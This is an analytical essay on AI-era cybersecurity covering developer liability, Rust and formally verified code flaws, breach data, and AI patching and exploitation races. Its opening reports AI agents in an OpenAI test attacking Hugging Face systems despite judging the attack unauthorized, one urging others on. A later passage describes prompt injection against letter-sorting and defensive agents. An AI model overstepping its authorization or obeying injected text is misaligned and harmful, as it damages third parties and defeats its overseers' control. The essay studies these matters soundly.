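A program has no money to lose and cannot go to prison. It could still avoid illegal acts because its developers trained it to, but the Hugging Face agents show that nobody can rely on this. One reasoned that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and might be risky, then gave the goal as a reason to continue. Another paused because it thought it should not harm real systems. A third then posted an order to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline.

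A human attacker who makes no progress will usually try an easier target, and deterrence by denial depends on that. But OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that appeared impossible, and that some took greater risks the longer they tried. A strong enough barrier can still stop such an agent from succeeding, but the agent may keep trying.

The agents were also wrong about what they would gain. Most of them already had the right answer but believed that the scoring would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so their days of work on Hugging Face's systems didn't raise their scores. A penalty matched to the real gain can't deter an attacker that misjudges that gain so badly.

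### Making developers pay

The developer does have money to lose, and it decides how to train and contain its agents. Suppose a more secure test environment would cost a company $1 million a year and reduce the yearly chance of an escape that does $50 million of damage to others from 4% to 1%. On average, this would prevent $1.5 million of damage a year, so the environment is worth building. A company that had to pay for all the damage it caused would save money by building it. But if the company expects to pay for only half, it would save an average of $750,000 a year, which is less than the environment costs, so it has a financial reason not to build it.

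Under a negligence rule, the victim has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, and proof that the developer ignored warnings would be important evidence. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the damage however careful it was. One advantage of strict liability for AI agents is that the victim doesn't have to judge whether the developer's training methods were reasonable, which an outsider such as Hugging Face can hardly do. But it could be harsh on a developer whose agent did something no expert had foreseen.

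OpenAI's response shows that a large company can react strongly to an incident regardless of what the courts do. It locked away the model responsible, delayed training its most advanced models, restricted internet access in its tests and devoted more computing power to monitoring its agents' reasoning. OpenAI had its reputation and its own security to protect, so its response is not evidence that liability works. Liability would matter more for companies that care less about their reputation or security.

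Liability also has weaknesses. A small company may go bankrupt before it has paid for the damage, so a large potential claim deters it no more than a medium-sized one. Developers of open-weight models can argue that whoever removed the safeguards should pay, and that person may be impossible to find. OpenAI expects models from other developers, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon.

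The more serious objection is that liability could discourage honesty. Hugging Face learned who had attacked it because OpenAI kept detailed records, investigated them and told the truth. A company that expects its records to be used against it in court might keep fewer of them, or test its models less thoroughly. A law could reduce this risk by requiring developers to keep logs and report incidents, and by penalising concealment more heavily than the accident itself. Enforcing it would still require inspectors who can tell when logs or reports are missing.

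The hospital would face a similar problem if it bought a standing defender. If a repair service damages a program, its records show who requested the work and what the service had permission to change. But if a standing defender disables a supplier's server on its own initiative, nobody at the hospital chose that target, and the supplier will still want compensation. Before turning the system on, the hospital should have a written agreement with the vendor about who would pay for such damage.

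## What safe code and proofs leave open

Suppose the hospital's vendors did everything that supporters of hardening recommend, rewriting every program in a memory-safe language and proving the most important parts correct, and the hospital installed each update the same day. The more attacks still succeeded, the stronger the case would be for also spending money on response, disruption or deterrence.

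No hospital like this exists, but auditors have looked for flaws in memory-safe programs, and researchers have looked for them in verified ones. Records of real breaches also give some idea of how often attackers need a software flaw.

### The audit of Ubuntu's Rust tools

Every Linux system has small programs that copy, move, delete and list files. The usual version, GNU coreutils, is written in C and about 40 years old. In release 25.10 of Ubuntu, a popular form of Linux, the company Canonical replaced it with uutils, a new version in Rust.

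Canonical then hired the security firm Zellic to look for flaws before the next long-term release. According to Ubuntu's *An update on rust-coreutils*, Zellic found 113 issues in two rounds between December 2025 and March 2026. The first round covered the most sensitive tools and produced 73 findings. Zellic rated seven of these critical and 11 high (Coopersmith, 2026, *Security audit of rust-coreutils*). In April 2026 Canonical disclosed 44 numbered vulnerabilities in uutils, most of them found in the audit.

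Timing flaws were the largest group. They arise when a program checks or prepares something and acts on it a moment later. The `install` tool, for example, replaced a file by deleting it and then creating a new one with the same name. The operating system looks up the name again at each step, so between the two steps another user of the machine could create a link with that name pointing to the system's password file. The tool would then follow the link and overwrite the password file, which the operating system would allow because an administrator was running the tool. Rust's compiler accepts both steps because they use memory correctly. The fix is to tell the operating system to create the file only if nothing with that name exists, which combines the check and the action.

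Canonical kept the GNU tools for copying, moving and deleting files in Ubuntu 26.04 because of flaws like this. It said developers had resolved the vast majority of the issues, but Funk (2026), in *uutils coreutils CVEs*, found three of the numbered flaws in a fully updated copy of Ubuntu 26.04. Funk works on the GNU version and admits he may overestimate how much the flaws matter.

Other flaws came from small differences between the new tools and the old ones. One tool that changes permissions on many files reported success if the last change worked, even when earlier ones had failed. The worst flaw let a local attacker run code with an administrator's rights, because a tool looked up a user's name after entering a folder that the attacker might control. The GNU tool looks up the name before entering the folder. A line-by-line translation, like the one Sumner chose for Bun, would probably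 have kept that order.

corrode's *Bugs Rust Won't Catch*, an analysis by the Rust consultant Matthias Endler, points out which flaws were absent. The audit found no buffer overflows and no use-after-free errors. Nor did it find any case of a program freeing the same memory twice, reading memory it had never filled, or letting two tasks change the same data at once. GNU coreutils has had many such errors, and Endler lists nine memory errors and crashes from versions released between 2021 and 2026. He adds that the Rust tools may still contain memory errors that the auditors missed.

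Endler also thinks timing flaws are in some ways easier to avoid in C. Rust's most convenient functions take a file's name each time, whereas C programmers more often keep using a file they have already opened. The rewrite therefore removed most flaws of one kind but made timing flaws slightly more likely.

Most of these flaws are useful only to someone who already has an account on the machine. That limits the danger, but the hospital's intruders had such an account on Friday evening.

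### Flaws in other Rust packages

In August 2026, the security researcher Sergey Gordeychik published *rust-in-peace* (Sergei G, 2026), the results of an AI-assisted search for flaws in popular Rust packages and some larger programs that use them. He counts 63 flaws that he confirmed by making the real software fail, 71 reports to maintainers, and 33 fixes or other resolutions. Two of the flaws were in image-processing code in Chromium, the project behind Google's Chrome browser, and six were in OpenAI's coding tool, Codex.

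Many of the flaws let an attacker crash a program or make it run extremely slowly. Others were ordinary logic mistakes. A few involved memory safety, such as a number that was truncated before it reached unsafe code. These are one researcher's own figures, and they are counts rather than rates, so they can't be compared with the very low rate of memory flaws in Android's Rust code. But they fit the Ubuntu audit's result that most of the flaws left in Rust code are not memory errors.

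A proof can catch some of these remaining flaws. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes a bug found while verifying Microsoft's cryptographic library SymCrypt. One routine gave a few wrong bytes if a program asked for its output in several parts. Two new encryption standards use the routine in this way. The SymCrypt team had found the same bug independently by comparing the results of different versions.

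### Flaws around verified programs

A proof depends on its specification, the tools that check it, and the unverified code and hardware that the program uses. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined how often these fail. They studied three research systems designed to keep data consistent across several computers. In more than eight months of searching, they found no errors in the proved methods for doing this, although comparable systems without proofs had many.

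They did find 16 bugs elsewhere:

- Eleven were in the thin layer of code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. One server expected a whole request to arrive at once, and crashed when it received only part of one.
- Three were in the verification tools, and two of these could make the tools accept an incorrect program.
- Two were in specifications. One specification failed to require that the system carry out each request only once, so a duplicated message could count twice without violating the proof.

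Three prototypes and 16 bugs are a small sample, but later experience with real products is similar. HACL*, a verified cryptographic library that Firefox and Linux use, contains 135,000 lines of C and assembly code generated from verified source code, plus 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) reports that the library's developers found errors in the specifications twice in nine years, but that users more commonly found bugs in the connecting code.

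Bhargavan works at Cryspen, whose newer library, libcrux, is the subject of a dispute. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, describes 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library from the same company, which he calls CE Labs. Nine were in unverified code, and one of these caused decryption failures in Signal's newest encryption. Kobeissi places the other four in the specifications and proofs themselves, including a wrong constant and a missing step in a calculation. In February, Bhargavan wrote that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) disputes that. Both sides agree that bugs are common in code the proofs don't cover, and a user of a library labelled "verified" may not know which parts the proofs cover.

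*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, reports a clearer result from a weekend test of the compression library that AI had written and proved in Lean. The researcher removed every mention of the proofs and had Claude attack the program. After 105 million test runs, Claude had found no memory errors in the library's own code. It did find a way to crash the part that opens archive files, for which nobody had written a proof, and a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program needs to run.

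### When the proof checker is wrong

An untrusted AI can safely write proofs only if the checker rejects every invalid one. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two flaws in the kernel that checks proofs. A researcher found the first with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to release notes from Lean (2026).

The second was found through a repository that claimed to disprove the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted the forged proof and reported that it relied on no extra assumptions. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) explains that another checker, Nanoda, also accepted it. Having several independent kernels is meant to guard against a flaw in any one of them. Nanoda didn't have the same flaw as Lean's kernel, according to Lean (2026), but the forger, Ramana Kumar, had exploited a different flaw in Nanoda.

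Lean's developers had a fix within a day of the report. An attacker would also have had to get someone to run a malicious program while building the proof. But Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, expects more such cases, because AI is very good at exploiting flaws in kernels. Training that rewards a model for each accepted proof could also reward forged ones. Using more checkers would still help, since a forger would need a working flaw in every one.

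Users can detect some false proofs without a better kernel. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a bug that allowed a very short false proof of a theorem that took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. The false proof depended on trusting Lean's compiler, and anyone who used Lean to list the proof's assumptions would have seen this.

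The tools that prepare a program for proof can be wrong too. In *Verification Facade* (2026), Kobeissi argues that the tool used to translate libcrux's Rust code for its proofs sometimes changes what the code means, in which case the proof would be about a slightly different program.

### Secrets that leak through hardware

In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, a group of flaws in most modern processors. To save time, a processor predicts whether a check will pass, starts on the next steps before the check finishes, and discards the results if the prediction was wrong. The discarded steps still leave traces in the cache, a small store of recently used data. An attacker's program can work out what those steps read by measuring how quickly memory responds.

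The processor can therefore briefly read past a limit even when the length check has been proved correct. The main seL4 proof doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the hardware behaves as described. Similarly, cryptographers write code that takes the same time whatever the secret key is, but a compiler may turn it into code whose timing depends on the key. Bhargavan says that Cryspen does not prove that the compiled version of libcrux is free of such timing differences.

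Criminals who want a ransom have much easier ways to break in than side channels like these. Side channels matter more to cloud companies, which run programs from different customers on the same processor.

### Breaches that need no software flaw

The telecoms company Verizon collects records of security breaches from almost a hundred organizations, including police forces, insurers and investigators. Its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 breaches from roughly the year to autumn 2025. In 31% of them, attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability. Another 16% began with phishing, a message that tricks someone into revealing a password or opening a harmful file. In 13%, attackers abused credentials such as stolen passwords, and in 6% they used pretexting, an invented story that persuades someone to help. Other or unidentified routes account for the remaining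 third.

These shares leave out breaches caused by mistakes or by insiders who misused their access, which better code would rarely prevent. In healthcare, staff mistakes have been among the main types of breach since Verizon began tracking the sector. Attackers got in by exploiting vulnerabilities in only 20% of the healthcare breaches counted, so if the hospital is typical, perfect code would have blocked the initial entry in only about a fifth of them.

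It would be wrong to conclude that perfect code prevents 31% of breaches overall, or 20% in hospitals. Attackers choose their route according to what is easy at the time. Take 100 break-ins, of which 31 begin with a software flaw. If every flaw disappeared, some of the attackers would try something else:

remaining break-ins = 69 + (31 × s × r)

Here s is the share of those attackers who try another route, and r is their chance of success. About 77 break-ins remain if half try and half of those succeed, and about 91 remain if 90% try and 80% of those succeed. We can't tell from Verizon's figures which estimate is closer to the truth, because they come from a year in which all the routes were open.

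Counting attacks only by their first step could also understate how many safe code would stop. An intruder who enters with a stolen password often needs a software flaw later, and safe code would stop some of these attacks then. Attackers can also use a method far more often than first steps show. Credential abuse began 13% of the breaches but played some part in 39%, according to CIS's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR*.

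The shares also change quickly. Exploited vulnerabilities accounted for 20% a year earlier, Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR* reports. Researchers attribute the rise since then more to slow patching than to AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*. Some changes come only from how Verizon counts. TechTarget notes that Verizon separated pretexting from credential misuse in the 2026 edition, which makes credential abuse harder to compare with earlier years.

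### What better design can still remove

Supporters of hardening can reply that code is only one of the things people can design well. Sign-in is their best example. When a fake website tricks a nurse into typing her password, the attackers have all they need. A passkey prevents this in three steps:

1. When the nurse registers, her phone or computer creates a secret key for the hospital's website and never shows it to her.
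2. When she signs in, the website sends a random number. Her browser adds the address of the site she is actually visiting, and her device signs both with the key.
3. The hospital's website checks the signature and the address.

The nurse's device has no key for the fake site's address, and the real site would reject a signature made for any other address. Even a convincing fake page can't trick her into revealing her key, because she has never seen it.

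Attackers can still call the helpdesk, claim to be the nurse and ask it to register a new phone. The hospital could guard against this too by requiring staff to register devices in person. But organizations are often slow to adopt even simpler measures. Verizon found that only 23% of outside suppliers had fully fixed missing or weak multi-factor authentication on their cloud accounts. Fixing half the cases of weak passwords and wrongly set permissions took almost eight months.

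A misconfiguration is a setting that gives people access they should not have, such as a storage folder that anyone on the internet can open. Software can check access settings against a written rule each time someone changes them, which is a suitable job for a bounded service. If the rule itself is wrong, the software can't find the misconfigurations that follow it.

Malicious updates are harder to prevent. A digital signature proves who sent an update but not that it is harmless, and memory safety doesn't help because the harmful code does what its author intended. In March 2026, someone published a Rust package that appeared to imitate another library. The package contained no harmful code, but Rust's package registry removed it because the same account owned two others linked to malicious code. RustSec's *safe-agent-rs was removed from crates.io for being affiliated with malicious code*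 (2026) records 4,138 downloads. Large programs include too many packages for anyone to read them all closely. In the discussion under Canonical's announcement, a reader counted 523 entries in uutils's list of packages and asked whether anyone had audited them. A developer had already explained there that Ubuntu's new tracking tool can identify programs built with known vulnerabilities but can't detect new ones.

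Insiders already have the permissions they abuse, so least privilege can limit the damage but not prevent it. People inside the organization caused 19% of healthcare breaches, although that figure includes mistakes.

AI agents give attackers another route. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and it can't reliably tell them apart. Suppose the hospital uses an agent to sort letters from outside clinics. A letter could contain a sentence telling the agent to send a patient's file to an unknown address, and the agent might obey, even with every program involved working correctly. The best protection is to divide the work so that the agent that reads letters can't send files and can only choose a department from a list.

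That protection is hardest to apply to an AI defender. The agent has to read records of what an intruder did, and the intruder can choose some of the words in them, such as file names and sign-in names. If the agent can also disconnect machines, the intruder may be able to give it orders through those words.

Software design can close off an attack route when a program can determine in advance which actions are legitimate. This doesn't work when an attack uses an action that staff need to take every day and only the reason for it is wrong.

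| Route | What design can remove | What someone still has to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in code | Most memory errors, and violations of proved properties | Crashes and odd behaviour in unproved parts |
| Stolen passwords | Most phishing, through passkeys | A signed-in account behaving unlike its owner |
| Deception of staff | Risky changes made by one person over the phone | Staff whom a caller has persuaded to misuse their own access |
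| Misconfiguration | Settings that break a written rule | Rules that no longer fit how people work |
| Malicious updates | Updates from unknown senders, and access the program doesn't need | A trusted program that starts doing something new |
| Insiders | Access outside a person's job | Misuse of access within the job |
| Instructions hidden from an agent's owner | Harmful actions that the agent has no permission to take | Bad choices among the actions it may take |

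The entries in the last column differ in how soon someone has to notice them. If a clerk reads a few celebrities' records each week, a monthly review may catch it soon enough. But if a trusted program on every computer begins to encrypt files at four in the morning, the hospital has only minutes to stop it.

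## Whether finding and fixing flaws can outpace attackers

The hospital's vendor wrote its file-transfer program in C and may need years to replace it. Until then, the hospital's safety depends partly on whether defenders can find each flaw, write a correct fix, release it to customers and install it on every machine before attackers exploit the flaw. The vendor had released a correct fix nine days before the attack, but the hospital had not finished installing it.

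Attackers can learn of a flaw in two ways. They can find it before the defenders do, which gives them a zero-day, and the defenders may not know there is anything to fix. Or they can wait for the fix and compare the new version of the program with the old one to locate the flaw, which gives them an n-day. AI can speed up both methods, so a vendor that releases fixes faster does little to protect customers who are slow to install them.

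### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The largest public test of automatic repair was a DARPA competition that ended in August 2025. Seven teams entered AI systems that had to find and repair flaws in widely used open-source programs. The organizers had planted 63 flaws, most modelled on old ones. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that the final lasted about 143 hours, during which no team could touch its system.

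Most of the systems combined a fuzzer with a language model. The model read the code, picked out suspicious places and wrote small scripts to produce inputs for testing them. The fuzzer then varied those inputs. If an input crashed the program, that proved there was a flaw, and a model looked for the cause and wrote a patch. The system rebuilt the program, tried the crashing input again and usually ran the project's own tests. If anything failed, the model tried again.

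DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems in the final found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%). In the semifinal a year earlier, they found 37% and repaired 25%. Some accounts of the final give 77% and 61% because Carney's *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* put the number of planted flaws at 70, which DARPA later corrected to 63.

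The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. They produced 11 patches for real flaws in Java programs but none for those in C.

Patches took an average of 45 minutes. The often-quoted cost of $152 is per successful submission, including those that only proved a flaw exists. The seven teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one of them repaired. Much of that money went on teams duplicating each other's work, so a single good system should cost less.

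Zhang and colleagues, several of whom helped build the winning system, doubt that the challenges were exceptionally hard. When they later ran an ordinary fuzzer on the relevant parts of the programs, it found 34 of the 63 planted flaws without any AI. The winner also owed much of its lead to reliability, since its two closest rivals stopped working partway through. The final is good evidence that machines can find and fix many routine flaws unattended. It provides little evidence about subtle flaws, and none about releasing and installing patches, because no customers were waiting for them.

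### Whether the patches are correct

A patch can stop the known crash and still be wrong. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (2026), Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of 1Password, a password manager company, tested two leading models on harder repairs. They chose six serious flaws, including one in the Linux kernel and one in Chrome, that developers had disclosed so recently that the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training. Each correct fix required changes in several places.

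The researchers had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 make 6,480 attempts, with instructions of varying quality. They excluded 400 in which a model seemed to have looked for the official fix. The rest turned out as follows, according to 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026):

- 26.0% fixed the flaw without harming anything else.
- 20.1% fixed the flaw but changed how the program behaved, for example by rejecting valid input.
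- 53.9% left the flaw in place, added a new one, or both.

The company had expected a success rate above 67%. Even when the models received only correct guidance, they produced a clean fix 31% of the time, and when they received wrong information about the cause, the rate fell to 15%. More than a third of the patches that fixed the flaw were fragile, because they blocked the way to a dangerous operation without removing the operation.

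An attempt cost an average of $2.11 with ChatGPT and $2.81 with Claude, so at a 26% success rate, each clean fix cost roughly $8 to $11 in model use. Checking which patches are clean costs more than generating them.

These results probably understate what a careful team could achieve. Critics told 1Password that its default settings and cost limits may have limited the models' performance, and the six flaws were deliberately difficult. Some grades may also be wrong, because the two models graded the patches and people reviewed the cases where the models disagreed.

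Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) is more encouraging. Members of the team that won DARPA's competition gave ten combinations of models and coding tools the 63 planted flaws, along with an input that triggered each one. The best combinations repaired about 45, compared with 33 for a tool from 2025. But the researchers read all 630 patches and found that, even for the best combination, about 20% of those that had passed every automatic check were wrong. Some, for instance, enlarged a buffer instead of correcting the calculation that made it overflow.

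The two studies are compatible because the flaws Team Atlanta worked on were more ordinary, and each came with an input that triggered it. A software vendor will have flaws of both kinds, so AI could clear much of its backlog, but the vendor would need experts to fix the rest and to tell which patches are sound. 1Password quotes Anthropic's view that patches are being written faster than they are checked, and that the remedy is to judge them by running the program instead of reading the code. Anthropic would still have a specialist make the final decision.

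Giving the AI more autonomy may not help. *Are AI-Generated Fixes Secure?* (2025) found that agents' patches added a significant number of new flaws, particularly when the models had more autonomy. Patches that changed more files, or that started from a vague description of the problem, were also riskier. The study tested older models, but Mierczuk and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about newer ones.

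### Finding flaws before release

AI companies now search for flaws themselves. Google has an AI agent called Big Sleep that looks for flaws and an experimental system called CodeMender that repairs them, according to Scoop's *Google Threat Report Warns AI-Driven Cyber Operations Are Scaling*. In October 2024, Big Sleep found a memory flaw in SQLite, a database used in most phones and browsers. SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before the flaw reached an official release, so users did not have to install a patch.

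Most flaws are found after release, when a fix protects only the machines that install it. Google said in October 2025 that CodeMender had contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects in six months. Each fix then had to reach the products that include the code, and then the machines that run those products. Mozilla's AI-assisted fixes to Firefox were easier to distribute because most copies of the browser update themselves.

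Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Project Daybreak apply leading models to important software that other people maintain. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that progress on software security used to be limited by finding flaws and is now "limited by how quickly we can verify, disclose, and patch." Mierczuk and colleagues examined two patches from Daybreak and say their tests would have helped defenders see the patches' limitations.

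### How quickly attackers use a published flaw

PaperCut is a program that schools, hospitals and offices use to manage printing. On 27 August 2026, its maker warned of serious flaws in the version that customers run on their own servers. Attackers were already using one of the flaws. Three days later, 47% of the installations that researchers could see were still unpatched (Paganini, 2026, *Hackers Are Probing PaperCut Servers, and 47% Still Have No Patch*).

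On 31 August, another attacker started with an empty folder. According to a reconstruction by GreyNoise, a security company that watches attackers through a network of sensors, the attacker's AI compared the old and new versions of PaperCut, developed working exploits and tested them. It broke into its first real victim just under four hours after it began. The next morning, hundreds of AI agents broke into 11 organizations in 26 seconds. By the end of 2 September, they had compromised at least 440 installations at 395 identified organizations in 48 countries.

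The four hours are counted from when the attacker started work, not from the warning. Anyone who installed the patch within four days was safe from this campaign, though not from earlier attackers. The hospital took more than nine days to install its last patch, and at that pace it would have been too late for both.

The attackers gained control of the whole network at only 12 organizations, but they had not yet followed up on every break-in, so this doesn't prove that the other networks were well defended. A web firewall did stop at least one attempt, and GreyNoise concludes that ordinary hardening still helps.

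In November 2026, Google described another attacker working in a similar way, using a framework called exploit_agent that its researchers found on an exposed server alongside stolen data. The framework compares software before and after a security update, looks for the flaw and prepares an attack. Google says attackers do this "all without human involvement", in an announcement that also recommends its own AI defence products. The fuller findings are more cautious, and Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World's Cyber Defense Window* points out that Google did not show that every exploit worked or that every stage was autonomous.

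Defenders had even less time to respond to the flaws known as PHP2Shell, disclosed in October 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the first attempts to exploit them after disclosure came 19 minutes later, and that Amazon had detected an attempt four days before disclosure. Some attempts may have failed, so the 19 minutes doesn't measure how soon an attack succeeded. The earlier attempt matters more because no fix had been published for customers to install.

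Defenders sometimes fix a flaw before attackers can exploit it widely. In May 2026, Google said it had identified a zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. According to The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit*, the criminals planned to use it on a large scale, but Google found the flaw and worked with the vendor to patch it first.

The Zero Day Clock, a public dashboard, tries to measure the overall trend by averaging the time to exploit over many flaws. The average fell from one week in 2025 to one day in 2026, and the Clock projects that it will be one minute in 2027.

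The direction is plausible, but there are good reasons to distrust the exact figures. The average covers only flaws that attackers are known to have used, and they never use most flaws. It also tends to make recent years look worse. Suppose attackers exploit half of a year's flaws after one day and the other half after 400 days. The true average is about 200 days, but at the end of the year attackers have exploited only the first half, so the measured average is one day.

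The forecast is even weaker. A fall from a week to a day is a sevenfold drop, and another sevenfold drop would bring the average to about three and a half hours. Getting from one day to one minute would take a 1,440-fold drop.

### A model of the race

A simple calculation shows what the defenders have to achieve. Suppose a program has N flaws. Attackers find each one with probability 0.2, and defenders fix each one first with probability 0.9, where fixing includes installing. Attackers can use a flaw if they find it and the defenders are too late, which has a probability of:

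0.2 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.02

If every flaw is independent of the others, the chance that attackers can use at least one is:

1 − 0.98ᴺ

Attackers have an 87% chance of winning at least one race when there are 100 flaws, even though defenders win nine races out of ten, and a 10% chance when there are five. The table shows how these results change if defenders become faster, or if AI lets attackers find 80% of the flaws instead of 20%.

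| Flaws | Share that defenders fix first | Risk if attackers find 20% | Risk if attackers find 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 87% | over 99% |
| 100 | 95% | 63% | 98% |
| 100 | 99% | 18% | 55% |
| 30 | 90% | 45% | 92% |
| 5 | 90% | 10% | 34% |

If the number of flaws stayed at 100, defenders would have to fix 99.5% of them before attackers got to them, instead of 90%, to reduce the risk to 10%. They would also have to maintain that rate as attackers improved.

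Removing a whole class of flaw avoids those races. If 70 of the 100 flaws are memory errors and the vendor translates the program into a memory-safe language, 30 remain and the risk falls to 45%. This lowers the risk more than halving the number of races the defenders lose. The risk is still high, so the vendor would need to keep looking for the other 30.

### When the chances are not independent

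Under the model's assumptions, defenders are as likely to have fixed a flaw that attackers find as any other flaw. In practice, both sides may use similar AI tools and find the same easy flaws. Suppose 50 of the 100 flaws are easy and 50 are hard. Attackers find 40% of the easy ones and none of the hard ones, while defenders fix 98% of the easy ones and 82% of the hard ones first. Attackers still find 20% of all flaws and defenders still fix 90%, but the risk drops from 87% to 33% because defenders have fixed more of the flaws that attackers can find.

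If the attackers instead specialize in the hard flaws, finding 40% of those and none of the easy ones, the risk rises to 98%. Defenders who measure success by how many flaws they fix could easily miss this.

Delays can also have a shared cause. Suppose the hospital installs every fix in time during 90% of the year, but installs none during the other 10% because its only technician is on leave. At a random moment, the chance that attackers have a usable flaw is about 10% if the program has 100 flaws and 7% if it has five. Removing 95 flaws lowers that chance by only about three percentage points, so the hospital would gain more by training a second technician.

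Removing classes of flaw therefore helps most when defenders lose races to attackers one at a time, for unrelated reasons, and much less when they lose them all at once because fixes are no longer being installed.

### Whether flaws are few or many

The value of searching for flaws also depends on how many there are. In a 2014 talk, the security expert Dan Geer asked whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. If they are sparse, each fix makes the software noticeably safer, but if they are dense, attackers will find another. Bruce Schneier's April 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, still lists this question among the unknowns.

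Two separate searches of the same program give a rough estimate of how many flaws it has. Suppose one team finds 50 flaws and another finds 40, and 20 are on both lists. The second team found 40% of the first team's flaws, so its 40 flaws are probably about 40% of the total, and the program has about 100. If only two flaws were on both lists, the estimate would be 1,000. Teams that use similar AI tools will tend to find the same flaws, which makes the estimate too low.

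Recent evidence suggests that large programs have many flaws. Of the 18 real flaws that teams found in DARPA's final, the maintainers had independently found only one. Mozilla made 423 fixes in one month to a browser that experts had been examining for two decades. If later searches with stronger models found far fewer flaws, that would be a good sign for defenders.

Repairs and new code can also add flaws. If the defenders repair 90 of the 100 flaws and one repair in ten adds a new flaw, 19 remain instead of 10. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?* reports that AI-written code is about as likely to contain vulnerabilities as human-written code, so programmers who use AI to write twice as much code may also produce twice as many flaws. The same study found that AI's rate of detecting and repairing flaws rose from roughly 50% in October 2024 to 75–80% a year later.

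### The balance between offence and defence

The political scientist Robert Jervis proposed in 1978 that war is more likely when attacking is easier than defending, and scholars have argued for decades about which is easier online. Lohn collects nine arguments for each side. For example, attackers may have the advantage because they need to succeed only once, as in the model above, or defenders may have it because attackers must get through every layer of defence. He concludes that AI will help attackers in some ways and defenders in others, with no single answer overall.

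*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. Its models suggest that extra investment favours attackers at first and defenders later. One of its examples is the search for software flaws. The theory applies well here because AI in effect gives both sides many more searchers.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side finds any given flaw with probability s. Attackers can use the flaws that they find and the defenders miss, so the expected number is:

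100 × s × (1 − s)

Attackers find the most flaws that defenders have missed when both sides search moderately well. If both search poorly, attackers find few flaws, and if both search almost perfectly, defenders have already found nearly every flaw.

This assumes defenders protect every customer as soon as they find a flaw. If only half the customers install each fix in time, the average customer is exposed to 100 × s × (1 − 0.5s) flaws.

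| Chance that each side finds a flaw | Usable flaws if all customers install in time | Usable flaws if half do |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 |

In the last column, better searching never favours the defenders. This column is fairly realistic for software that customers update themselves, since only roughly half of the visible PaperCut installations had the patch three days after the warning. Defenders could be worse off in practice, because attackers can also learn from each fix about a flaw they may have missed.

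Rescorla (2026) judges in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that attackers currently have the advantage and may keep it for some time. Schneier is more hopeful about new software, which developers can check for flaws before release, than about old software that nobody maintains. Both views are consistent with the table. Defenders could gain the advantage, but only where fixes reach the machines that need them.

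### Who controls installation

Suppose a vendor takes two weeks to write a patch and two weeks to release it, and a hospital takes nine days to install it. If AI writes the patch in 45 minutes, the total falls from 37 days to 23. But an attacker who learns about the flaw from the patch still has nine days to exploit it.

For phones, browsers and cloud services, the vendor controls both release and installation and can update most customers within days. For software on a company's own servers, such as the software hit in the PaperCut campaign, the vendor decides when to release a fix, but the customer decides when to install it. When the flaw is in an open-source library, the library's maintainers have to fix it and the vendor has to include the new version in its product before the customer can install it.

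Large organizations wait to install an update until they have tested it, because it can break a system that other systems rely on. Schneier suggests that AI could shorten the wait by testing each update in a copy of the customer's network. He also notes that customers who wanted to patch a product themselves would need different licence agreements, and someone would have to decide who is liable if their patch caused damage.

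The hospital can estimate how long testing is worthwhile. Suppose an untested update has a 2% chance of stopping incoming scans for a day, an average loss of 0.02 days. Each day without the update brings a 0.5% chance of an attack that stops them for three weeks, an average loss of about 0.1 days. Testing for more than about five hours would then lose more scanning time, on average, than it saves. The calculation would be different for a machine that delivers radiation to patients, and some devices cannot be patched.

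A customer can also reduce the danger before installing a patch. The hospital's server accepts connections from the whole internet, although only a few dozen clinics send it scans. If the technicians limit connections to those clinics' addresses as soon as a warning appears, the criminal group can no longer reach the flaw from outside. Eurasia Review recommends that organizations approve such restrictions in advance and measure the time from a warning to a confirmed protection, whether that is a patch or something else. This is a better measure than the time to install a patch, as long as the temporary restriction doesn't become an excuse to leave the flaw in place.

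### A repair pipeline that runs all year

Attackers can search for flaws every day of the year, so a vendor needs to search continuously too, but this may not require a standing agent. Although the systems in DARPA's final worked for six days without human help, each of their jobs started with a specific event, such as a new release, a proposed code change or a warning from another tool. The jobs had deadlines, the teams had fixed budgets, and each system ran on a closed network where it could reach little more than the organizers' server, the language models and the software it needed to build the programs. The systems could decide how to divide their effort, but not which programs to examine.

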